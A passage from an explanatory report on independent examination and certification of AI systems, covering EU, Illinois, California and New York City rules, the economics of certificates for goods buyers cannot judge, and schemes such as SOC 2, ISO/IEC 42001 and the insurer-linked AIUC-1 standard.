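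Randomly assigning certifiers to providers is the safeguard against leniency with the best experimental support, but it is used the least. Providers seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate choose their own certifier, and TÜV Austria's clients likewise choose it themselves. METR accepts no payment from Anthropic, but this is only a partial safeguard.

Copying the Gujarat reform would require an authority that can impose an examiner and collect the fees. The regulator there could close a plant that refused an audit, but about 30% of the plants in the experiment still filed no report in a given year. If certification is voluntary, the provider of an AI application could do without it. Random assignment also works best when examiners are interchangeable, and a laboratory that is good at testing mole-checking apps may know nothing about lending.

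The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly constructed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A lenient certificate would have that effect if a provider could cite it in its defence after something went wrong.

### Are there enough competent examiners?

More bad applications pass when examiners don't know enough to spot faults, just as when they ignore faults to please a client. Independence from clients does not help an examiner who cannot recognize leaked test data.

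In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted over 524 companies in the UK that offer AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. Together they contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. According to the roadmap, independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market and face "numerous barriers to success", even though many companies lack the skills to assess AI themselves.

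It also estimates that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, growing about 30% a year for eleven years, if Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI. Britain would then need nearly nineteen times as many examiners, unless they become far more productive.

People who see a real shortage can point to the unusual mix of skills the work requires. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies a person to assess every aspect of an AI system. The average British firm in the count is also small, at under £2 million a year, while a moderately deep examination of a single frontier developer can cost $1 million or more.

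The opposing view is that competent people would appear if anyone paid for competent work. Evidence from Gujarat gives this some support. When the researchers offered a fee that covered the cost of real measurements, more auditors volunteered than they could use, and audit firms that had been filing fictitious readings elsewhere proved able to take accurate ones.

The same undercutting could happen in AI. If a strict test of the mole app needs 30,000 photographs with reliable diagnoses, at €20 each, the photographs alone cost €600,000. A certifier that charges €30,000 to read the provider's documents will win most of the business, and laboratories that could run the strict test will have little reason to hire. An apparent shortage of skilled testers would then be partly due to a lack of clients willing to pay for them.

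However, pollution auditors used established methods that engineering colleges had taught for years. Examiners of AI are still working out some of their methods, and many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them. Higher fees could probably produce enough examiners for mole apps and lending software within a few years. For frontier models, the fees would have to fund salaries that compete with what the developers can offer.

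## Which laws require an outside examination

A provider that can sell its application without an examination has little reason to pay for a strict one. Governments could require an outside examination, but companies can still sell most AI applications in the EU and the United States without one. The table lists the main rules that call for an assessment, including one that is only a promise.

| Rule | Subject of the assessment | Who assesses it | Against what | Who sees the result |
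|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, AI in medical devices and similar products | The application and the provider's quality management | A notified body | The AI Act and the safety law for the product | The provider and the authorities |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems | The same | A notified body, or the provider if it follows official standards | The AI Act | The provider and the authorities |
| EU AI Act, other high-risk uses | The same | The provider | The AI Act | The authorities, on request |
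| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The largest AI developers | An independent auditor | The law and the developer's own safety framework | The public and the state, with redactions |
| New York City Local Law 144, since 2023 | Software that screens job applicants | An independent auditor | No pass mark | The public, in summary |
| White House accord, voluntary | The safety controls of AI companies | An outside auditor or evaluator | Whether the controls work | A committee of the company's board |

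When these rules require an outside examiner, the company being examined generally chooses and pays the examiner. None of the rules assigns examiners at random, as the reform in Gujarat did.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a provider may sell a "high-risk" system. The term covers AI in products that already need third-party approval under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, and a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including policing, education, hiring and access to credit.

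Most of the listed uses don't need a notified body, although the label suggests that an outsider examines all of these systems. The mole app does need one because it would count as a medical device, and medical device law generally requires a notified body to examine software that helps diagnose cancer. The same body would also check the app against the AI Act.

The bank's software is on the list too, because it scores the creditworthiness of individuals, but the provider carries out the assessment itself. The provider reviews its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and enters the software in an EU database. The authorities can ask for the documentation, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the software goes on sale.

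Biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd, are the only listed uses that may need assessment by a notified body. Providers can assess these systems themselves if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment. The factory's dent detector belongs to neither group and needs no assessment.

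It makes sense not to require an outside examination for the factory, which can check a good deal for itself. Exempting credit is harder to defend, because a loan applicant is about as unable to check the system as a patient is. According to the Act's preamble, the EU limited the role of professional certifiers "at least in an initial phase" because they had experience with product safety but not with these other risks. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new law.

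A notified body can see the training and test data, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can access the model's weights only after it has tried all other reasonable means and still cannot reach a conclusion. But the Act does not require it to test every system on new cases.

In its November 2023 position paper, *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems*, TÜV AUSTRIA objected mainly to that omission. The law was still a draft at the time. The company wanted statistical tests on independent random samples to be the binding core of every conformity assessment, and it rejected purely paper-based reviews of risky applications. It also complained that the standards committees regarded real performance guarantees as unrealistic. It said that, in its experience, audits of complex models had stayed within an "economically justifiable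 scope".

TÜV AUSTRIA gave no figures to support its claim about cost, and it sells such audits. The claim probably holds for some applications, but not for a promise as strict as the mole app's. The company was right that vague rules let two certifiers judge the same system differently. The final Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires providers to state their accuracy figures, but it sets no general minimum.

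General-purpose models come under separate rules. The makers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, and since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to conduct its own evaluations.

### Why the European rules are late

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into requirements that an examiner can check. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. The Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The draft standard on quality management reached public consultation only that October.

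Without standards, a provider of face recognition cannot assess its own system and has to find a notified body. The bank's provider can still assess itself, but has to decide largely on its own what "appropriate" accuracy means.

The EU has therefore postponed the high-risk rules through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules for the listed uses were due in August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products, the date has moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

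Certifiers also need the time. In 2025 the EU had about fifty notified bodies for medical devices, and manufacturers often waited more than a year for a certificate. These bodies can take on the AI checks only after the authorities confirm that they have the necessary expertise.

In the meantime, the mole app needs an assessment by a notified body under medical device law. Loan applicants are protected only by the general laws on equal treatment, consumer credit and data protection, none of which requires an outside examination of the software.

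### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to make AI developers hire outside auditors. Its law, SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

From 1 January 2028, developers must hire an independent auditor every year if they have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

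The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which requires the developer, among other things, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had fully followed a weak framework.

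Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the required contents of the audit report, which include every material deviation from the law, a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest among the audit staff. The list does not include a verdict on whether the models are safe.

Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary for their work, though the developer may make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, so these authorities do not automatically see more than the public does. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five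 years afterward.

WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, saw nothing in the bill to stop a next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Amendments then added details about who qualifies and what the audit must cover. Curran became a co-sponsor, but the industry group TechNet still objected that the state would be leaving subjective judgments to private actors.

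In its final form, the law requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bans payments that depend on the audit's result. Audits must also be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. TechNet had a point, because examiners of frontier AI have proposals, such as the four assurance levels, but no settled practice like the standards accountants have had for decades.

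A developer that skips the audit risks a modest fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Even a moderately thorough examination of a frontier developer can cost $1 million or more, so the first fine might be no higher than the auditor's bill. Bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent for companies of this size.

According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a developer may follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois law if Illinois has recognised the standard as equivalent, but the standard must include independent audits. The firm also thinks the audit requirement may make the Illinois law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than similar laws in California and New York, which only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

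### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

California has started by regulating the people who examine AI, through two laws it enacted on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires a developer to undergo an examination.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. These organisations may charge the companies a market rate, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending the organisations, for instance for misleading audit reports or cybersecurity lapses.

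Recognised organisations will report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on changes in their funding. They do not have to disclose what they found at particular companies.

California's law states that no developer has to take part in the scheme. It offers a small incentive to do so, because an audit under the recognised standards is relevant if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, though it does not settle the case. This is a sensible compromise because a provider gets some credit for a careful examination, while an injured patient can still argue that the examination was poor.

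The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before selling or conducting the audits the law covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors supply information about themselves, the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove offenders from the register. Registration makes auditors easier to identify and punish but, unlike recognition under SB 813, does not test their skill.

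The legislature weakened one safeguard. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the register as premature. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber argued that the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, so a register could make poor audits look credible. The final timetable addresses part of this objection, because the criteria under SB 813 are due a year before the register.

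Virginia has so far only required a study. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license independent auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition predicts a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes to plan. The group campaigns for such laws and advised legislators in Illinois and California.

### Voluntary commitments in Washington

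Outside examination of frontier models is still voluntary at the federal level. An executive order of June 2026 created a process for the government to vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but developers can decline (Newsday, 2026). The framework behind the process was not public in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it.

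On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks for:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
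2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The arrangement resembles how large companies supervise their accounts. It also goes further than the Illinois law in one respect, because the outsider must assess whether the controls work, not only whether the company has complied with a statute.

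However, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Desai warns that with terms this loose, two developers could keep the same promise with examinations of vastly different rigour.

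Congress has not yet passed a law on the subject. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would provide for evaluations but set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could still go ahead.

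### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has required outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies, which usually use the software rather than provide it. An employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must have had the tool independently audited within the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

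The audit consists mostly of calculating how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then dividing each group's rate by the highest rate. If the tool selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, however, so it would let an employer keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.6.

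In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these audits at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

More than 5% of the 391 employers may have obeyed the law, because some may not have used such tools at all and others could decide that the law did not apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several is outside the law and does not have to tell anyone. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a silent employer is obeying the law or violating it, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

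Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results, because a rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence in a lawsuit. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean that the tools were fair, or that employers with worse ratios did not publish them.

The fines are high enough to matter if the city notices the violation. They are $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost about $547,000.

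An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, found that the city's consumer protection department relied on complaints and received only two in about two years. Applicants often don't know that software has rejected them, and those who do may struggle to complain, since three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the right office. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

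Illinois should have less trouble than New York identifying who must be audited. Its thresholds are based on computing power and revenue, which are harder to dispute than the weight a recruiter gives to a score, and only a small number of developers exceed both. Those developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, a year before the audits begin, so the attorney general will have a list of names. But an auditor in Illinois has to decide what "substantially complied" means, while one in New York only has to calculate a ratio.

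### Mandatory or voluntary

The best argument for compulsory examination is that voluntary schemes let the worst providers opt out. A provider that expects to fail does not apply, and its customers may not notice the missing certificate. Market pressure is especially weak when the person at risk is not the customer. A bank, for example, chooses its credit-scoring software but may care more about defaults than about the creditworthy people the software rejects.

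A mandate can also attach penalties to a bad result, as in Gujarat, whereas a provider under a voluntary scheme can ignore an unfavourable report and never publish it.

Supporters often compare AI audits to financial ones. Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition told a California committee that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", Citizen Portal reports. The coalition adds that auditors risk their reputations, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Enron's audits were compulsory, its auditor was famous, and the fraud happened anyway. The example therefore supports mandatory audits only if the auditors are also strictly supervised.

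Those who prefer voluntary certification argue that assessment methods are not ready. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still notoriously difficult to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A law that prescribed today's tests could force companies to keep using them after better ones appeared. Voluntary schemes can change their criteria faster, and competing schemes can try different methods.

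The cost of testing is also harder for small providers to bear. If a strict test of the mole app costs €600,000, that is 60 cents per user for a provider with a million users and €120 per user for one with 5,000. Small providers, including some with better products, might have to leave the market. Illinois avoids this problem with a revenue threshold, since even a $1 million audit would cost a covered developer and its affiliates less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. Such an exemption would be hard to justify for medical apps, because a missed melanoma is just as dangerous when the company is small.

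The argument that examination methods are immature is much stronger for some applications than for others. Examiners know how to compare a lending model's error rates for men and women on past loans, and loan applicants have no say in which model the bank uses. Both facts favour a compulsory outside examination, yet the EU leaves this assessment to the provider. There is no agreed test for catastrophic risks from frontier models, but waiting for one could be very harmful. Illinois requires only an audit of whether developers follow their own published procedures, which examiners can do with existing methods.

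## What certificates do for companies that buy and sell AI

Where no law requires an outside examination, a provider will usually pay for one only if it expects the certificate to bring in customers or a higher price. Whether the certificate does so depends largely on how well buyers can tell good systems from bad ones without it.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists classify goods by when buyers learn how good they are. Buyers can inspect a search good, such as clothes, in the shop, but they have to try an experience good, such as wine, first (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after use. Repairs are a typical case. Customers still worry after paying, because the expert may have charged for work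 that was unnecessary or never done (Dulleck and Kerschbamer 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*).

The factory's dent detector is close to an experience good, while the mole app is a credence good for patients. The bank's software is a mix of the two, because the bank learns which borrowers default but not which applicants it wrongly refused.

### How good sellers leave the market

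Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. The paper's main example is used cars. Buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so both sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer even less.

The same can happen with AI. Suppose a market has equal numbers of good and bad systems. A good one is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply, while a bad one is worth 40 and costs 20. Buyers who cannot tell them apart offer the average value, 70. Sellers of good systems would lose 10 on each sale, so they leave. Buyers notice that only bad systems remain and lower their offer to 40. Each good system that goes unsold is a loss of 20, the difference between its value and its cost.

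With many grades of quality, trade can stop completely. In Akerlof's example, cars range evenly in value to their owners from zero upwards, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 1,000, owners offer only cars worth 1,000 or less to them. These cars are worth 500 on average to their owners and 750 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay 1,000. The same happens at any lower price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

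Sellers of good systems do not always leave the market. If at least two-thirds of the AI systems in the first example were good, buyers would offer 80 or more, and these sellers would stay.

Akerlof also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. A provider that has never tried its mole app on tens of thousands of new photographs doesn't know how often the app gives harmful answers. An examination would then produce new information that is useful to both the provider and the buyer. But applying for a certificate is also riskier for such a provider, because it can't be sure of passing even if its app is good.

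### How strict a certificate has to be

Now suppose that a certifier offers to examine any system for a fee of 5. All the good systems pass, and so does a share *b* of the bad ones. If every seller applies, there are *b* bad certified systems for each good one, and the average value of a certified system is

(100 + 40*b*) / (1 + *b*)

A good seller needs a price of at least 85 to cover its costs and the fee. The average reaches 85 only if *b* is one-third or less:

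| Bad systems that pass | Price of a certified system | Good seller's profit after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 94.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 in 5 | 90 | 5 |
| 1 in 3 | 85 | 0 |
| 1 in 2 | 80 | −5, so good sellers leave |

A certificate can therefore be fairly unreliable and still keep good sellers in the market. But if a third of bad sellers get certified, good sellers only break even, and bad sellers get the whole benefit because the certified ones sell something worth 40 for 85.

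A very strict test can also deter sellers of bad systems from applying. Passing raises the price of a bad system from 40 to at most 100, a gain of at most 60. If the chance of passing is less than one in twelve, the expected gain is smaller than the fee, and sellers who know that their systems are bad will not apply. Every certified system is then good, even though the test is imperfect. This works only if sellers have to pay for every attempt, including failed ones and retakes.

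Certifiers have a reason to be lenient when sellers pay them, but seller payment also has an advantage. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when sellers can buy certification, a missing certificate suggests that the seller has something to hide. If buyers commission the inspections instead, they learn nothing when no inspection takes place. This inference is still weak for AI. As long as certificates for individual applications are rare, a provider without one may have decided that certification was not worth the money.

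### Why a certifier may reveal very little

Although certifiers sell information, they can sometimes do best by withholding some of it. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) showed that in a certain class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best to reveal only whether a product is above some minimum standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains.

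In a simple example, ten finished programs are worth 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and copies cost nothing to make. The only certifier approves all ten. Buyers pay the average value of 55 for a certified program, and they would assume that a program without a certificate was the worst one, worth 10. Each seller will therefore pay up to 45 for a certificate. The certifier can collect up to 450 without telling buyers anything about which program is better.

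If the certifier published the exact value of each program, the sellers of the weaker ones would no longer pay, because the report would show their programs' low value. The certifier could then collect at most 150 from a uniform fee, for example by charging 30 for each of the five best programs.

Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, in a model where buyers know each certifier's rule and the certifier applies it honestly. In Gujarat, pollution auditors competed for clients but often filed false readings. Competition is likely to produce better information only if somebody can see how strict each certifier is.

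### Disclosure and warranties as alternatives

In July 2026, the Digital Trust Council published a paper by Papakonstantinou and colleagues to make the case for certification. The paper gives two reasons why it is not enough for providers to publish the information buyers lack. A provider that documents its system's weaknesses gives competitors and plaintiffs a list of them, while a rival that publishes little avoids that risk. Buyers also have limited trust in statements that nobody has verified.

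The first reason also applies to certificates that come with a detailed public report, unless only the examiner sees the most sensitive evidence.

Warranties are a stronger alternative. Akerlof lists them first among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, because they shift the risk from the buyer to the seller. In the example with good and bad systems, a seller could charge 100 and promise to pay back 60 if the system turned out to be bad. The promise would cost a good seller nothing, while a bad seller who made it would keep only 40, the same as from selling honestly, so good sellers would return to the market without having to pay an examiner.

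However, a warranty only works if somebody finds out that the system was bad. If buyers discover only one bad system in four, the warranty payment has to rise to 240 to have the same effect. The factory could use a warranty on its dent detector, because it can count missed dents and show them to a court, but the bank could not use one against wrongful refusals because it never discovers them.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested several remedies in a laboratory experiment on credence goods. Making sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem greatly improved the results, while letting buyers verify which service they had received helped only slightly. This supports warranties, but the experimenters knew what each buyer needed and could enforce liability perfectly. A court deciding whether a mole app or a bad photograph caused a missed melanoma would often need an expert examination anyway.

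Warranties and certificates can also complement each other. A start-up's warranty is worthless if the start-up goes bankrupt, unless an insurer backs it. The insurer will want to know how good the system is, and a certificate can help it find out.

### Security reports as a condition of purchase

The closest precedent for AI is SOC 2, a report in which an independent auditor assesses how securely a service company handles its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. No general law requires these reports, but according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, large companies began to demand independent evidence of security when choosing suppliers, and SOC 2 became effectively mandatory for many of the companies selling to them.

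They give no figures, but the account is plausible. A software company that loses a large contract because it has no report can easily justify paying for one. Customers benefit too, since one report can replace many inquiries. If 50 customers each sent a questionnaire that took ten hours to answer, the supplier would spend 500 hours on them.

But a report's popularity is weak evidence that it is informative. A purchasing department may require one mainly to show that it was careful, in case something goes wrong. If the department only checks that a report exists, suppliers will look for the cheapest and quickest auditor. The Journal of Accountancy, AICPA's own magazine, has reported warnings from accountants that promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports threaten the reports' credibility. The accusations against Delve also concerned SOC 2 audits. AICPA has since proposed changes to the SOC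 2 criteria.

SOC 2 therefore supports the part of the theory about demand, because it shows that buyers can make a voluntary examination commercially necessary without legislation. It doesn't show that buyers can tell a careful examination from a careless one.

### Who has adopted ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for an organisation's AI management system, could follow the same path, but accredited certification is recent. The American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that ANAB accredited in May 2025. Early certificate holders include Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Both sell AI services to other businesses and already have security certificates and staff to deal with auditors.

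These companies may have obtained certificates because large customers are beginning to ask for them, or because well-organised companies with big budgets would be the first to get one even if nobody asked. Telling the two explanations apart requires data on how often buyers reject a supplier for lacking the certificate, or how much more they pay a supplier that has it, and not just a count of certificates.

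Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated ten instruments for governing AI, including laws, standards and labels, on whether they give the market a usable signal. They rated six "none", including ISO/IEC 42001, and only one "strong", a Swiss scheme called the Digital Trust Label. They are proposing a new kind of certificate themselves, and "none" seems harsh for a certificate that companies advertise to customers. But they are right that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't show a buyer how two products compare.

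### What investors say

Investors could also reward good providers if they could recognise them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt their firm had enough expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their firm's ability to assess AI risks as good.

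ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, by the research lead of one of the organisations behind the survey, adds that 74% of respondents felt confident about environmental, social and governance matters in general, so their doubts seem to be specific to AI. This fits Akerlof's account well, since the investors believed that quality mattered but admitted they could not judge it.

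The evidence is thin, however. With 56 respondents, 14% is about eight people, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the 73%. People who answer a long survey on responsible AI are probably more interested in it than other investors. The survey also recorded what respondents believe about financial success and did not measure returns.

The organisers also have an interest in the result. One of them, Reframe Venture, offers investors a tool and training for assessing responsible AI. Another organiser, in Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey*, presents the findings as a sign that "the infrastructure that makes AI trustworthy is becoming investable". The same ImpactAlpha article says that large companies' purchasing requirements are turning responsible AI into a condition of sale, but gives no figures for how many have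 such requirements.

### Insurers as examiners

An insurer has more reason than most certifiers to be strict, because it pays when a system it approved causes an insured loss. Car insurers have long acted on this incentive by funding IIHS, the institute that analysed Waymo's crashes and also crash-tests new cars.

The reinsurer Munich Re has offered CertAI, an examination of AI systems, since 2022. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, CertAI assesses six factors that closely match the dimensions of the Fraunhofer catalogue. Fraunhofer IAIS is the service's technical partner. Munich Re holds a majority stake in CertX, a Swiss certification company that contributes to the service.

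CertAI has a fairly clear benefit for Munich Re, whose chief data officer said it would help the company meet growing demand for insurance from AI providers and assess AI risks better. Whether clients benefit is less certain. Fraunhofer IAIS states that the service promotes trust and acceptance, but as a partner it is not neutral, and it offers no evidence that examined systems sold better or caused fewer losses.

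### AIUC-1

The American start-up AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company) has gone further by combining a standard, a certificate and an insurance policy. Its standard, AIUC-1, is for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the company launched with $15 million from investors. Under its plan, auditors would try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and the price of insurance would depend on how safe the agent proved. The policy could cover the damage if, for example, an AI sales agent exposed customers' personal data.

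Rune Kvist, the chief executive, compares this to the discount drivers get for having airbags. Car insurers can calculate that discount from millions of accidents, but insurers of AI agents have only a few years of claims on products that change every few months. Kvist also predicted a $500 billion market by 2030, but that figure is best read as a founder's sales pitch.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. They should also ask which agent the audit covered, because the standard does not define "AI agent" and the provider decides which product to submit and which of its tools and data the audit includes.

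Zeltser is mainly concerned that AIUC has too many roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The provider chooses the auditor, who collects the other evidence and writes the report. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC's staff also help the provider fix gaps before they test the system. ISO/IEC 17065 forbids product certifiers to give this kind of advice.

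AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps, and Goldman reports that it works with insurance partners. Suppose that approving a doubtful agent brings in €40,000 in fees and premiums, and that the agent has a 5% chance of causing an insured loss of €1 million. The expected loss is €50,000, so a company that bears all of it should refuse. If insurance partners bear four-fifths of the loss and AIUC keeps €20,000 of the income, AIUC's expected loss is only €10,000, and approving the agent is profitable.

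Even an insurer that bears all the risk cares only about losses it has to pay for. For example, if an AI agent unfairly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may never find out and so never make a claim.

Several well-known organisations have adopted or supported AIUC-1. KPMG announced that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to have an AI product certified. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, obtained a certificate in May and said the tests used thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certificates to its public registry of providers.

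These announcements are weaker evidence of demand than they appear. KPMG sells assurance services, Fieldguide's platform supports AIUC-1 audits, and the Cloud Security Alliance helped to develop the standard. All three could benefit if it became popular, whether or not buyers outside the audit business want it. A large customer's refusal to buy an agent without the certificate would be stronger evidence.

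In October 2026, AIUC and AICPA announced a joint assurance certification for AI systems and agents that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI. The Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot that should launch fully in early 2027.

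Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense for buyers, because SOC 2 covers a supplier's general security and AIUC-1 covers what its agent might do. It also gives AIUC access to a report that purchasing departments already request. But the partners' description advertises a product that has not fully launched, and the word "independent" calls for some caution because AIUC also sells the insurance.

### Costs to small firms

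Even a perfect test can drive some good small providers out of the market, because they spread the cost of an examination over fewer sales. In the example with good and bad systems, a good seller makes 20 on each system before paying for a certificate, so an examination that costs 5,000 in total pays off only for providers that sell more than 250 systems.

Small providers may also need a certificate more than large ones do. Akerlof notes that a brand name reassures buyers, partly because they can punish a bad product by not buying from the company again, and that companies often put an old brand on a new product. A large software company can therefore use its name to sell its first AI agent. A certificate could help an unknown start-up compete, if it can afford one.

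A company selling AI may need more than one certificate. Fieldguide has a SOC 2 report and certificates for both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, and Zeltser advises buyers who see an AIUC-1 certificate to check for ISO/IEC 42001 as well. Each of the three has its own audits and fees. Schellman estimates that the AIUC-1 process takes most companies four to eight weeks. A firm with a compliance department can manage that, but it would seriously interrupt work at a firm with six employees.

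Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose several levels of certificate to spread the cost. The lowest would use evidence that many responsible companies already have, such as test results and incident records. But their main examples come from the leading AI developers. A small firm may have to create most of these records from scratch, so even the lowest level could be expensive.

### When the minimum becomes the most anyone does

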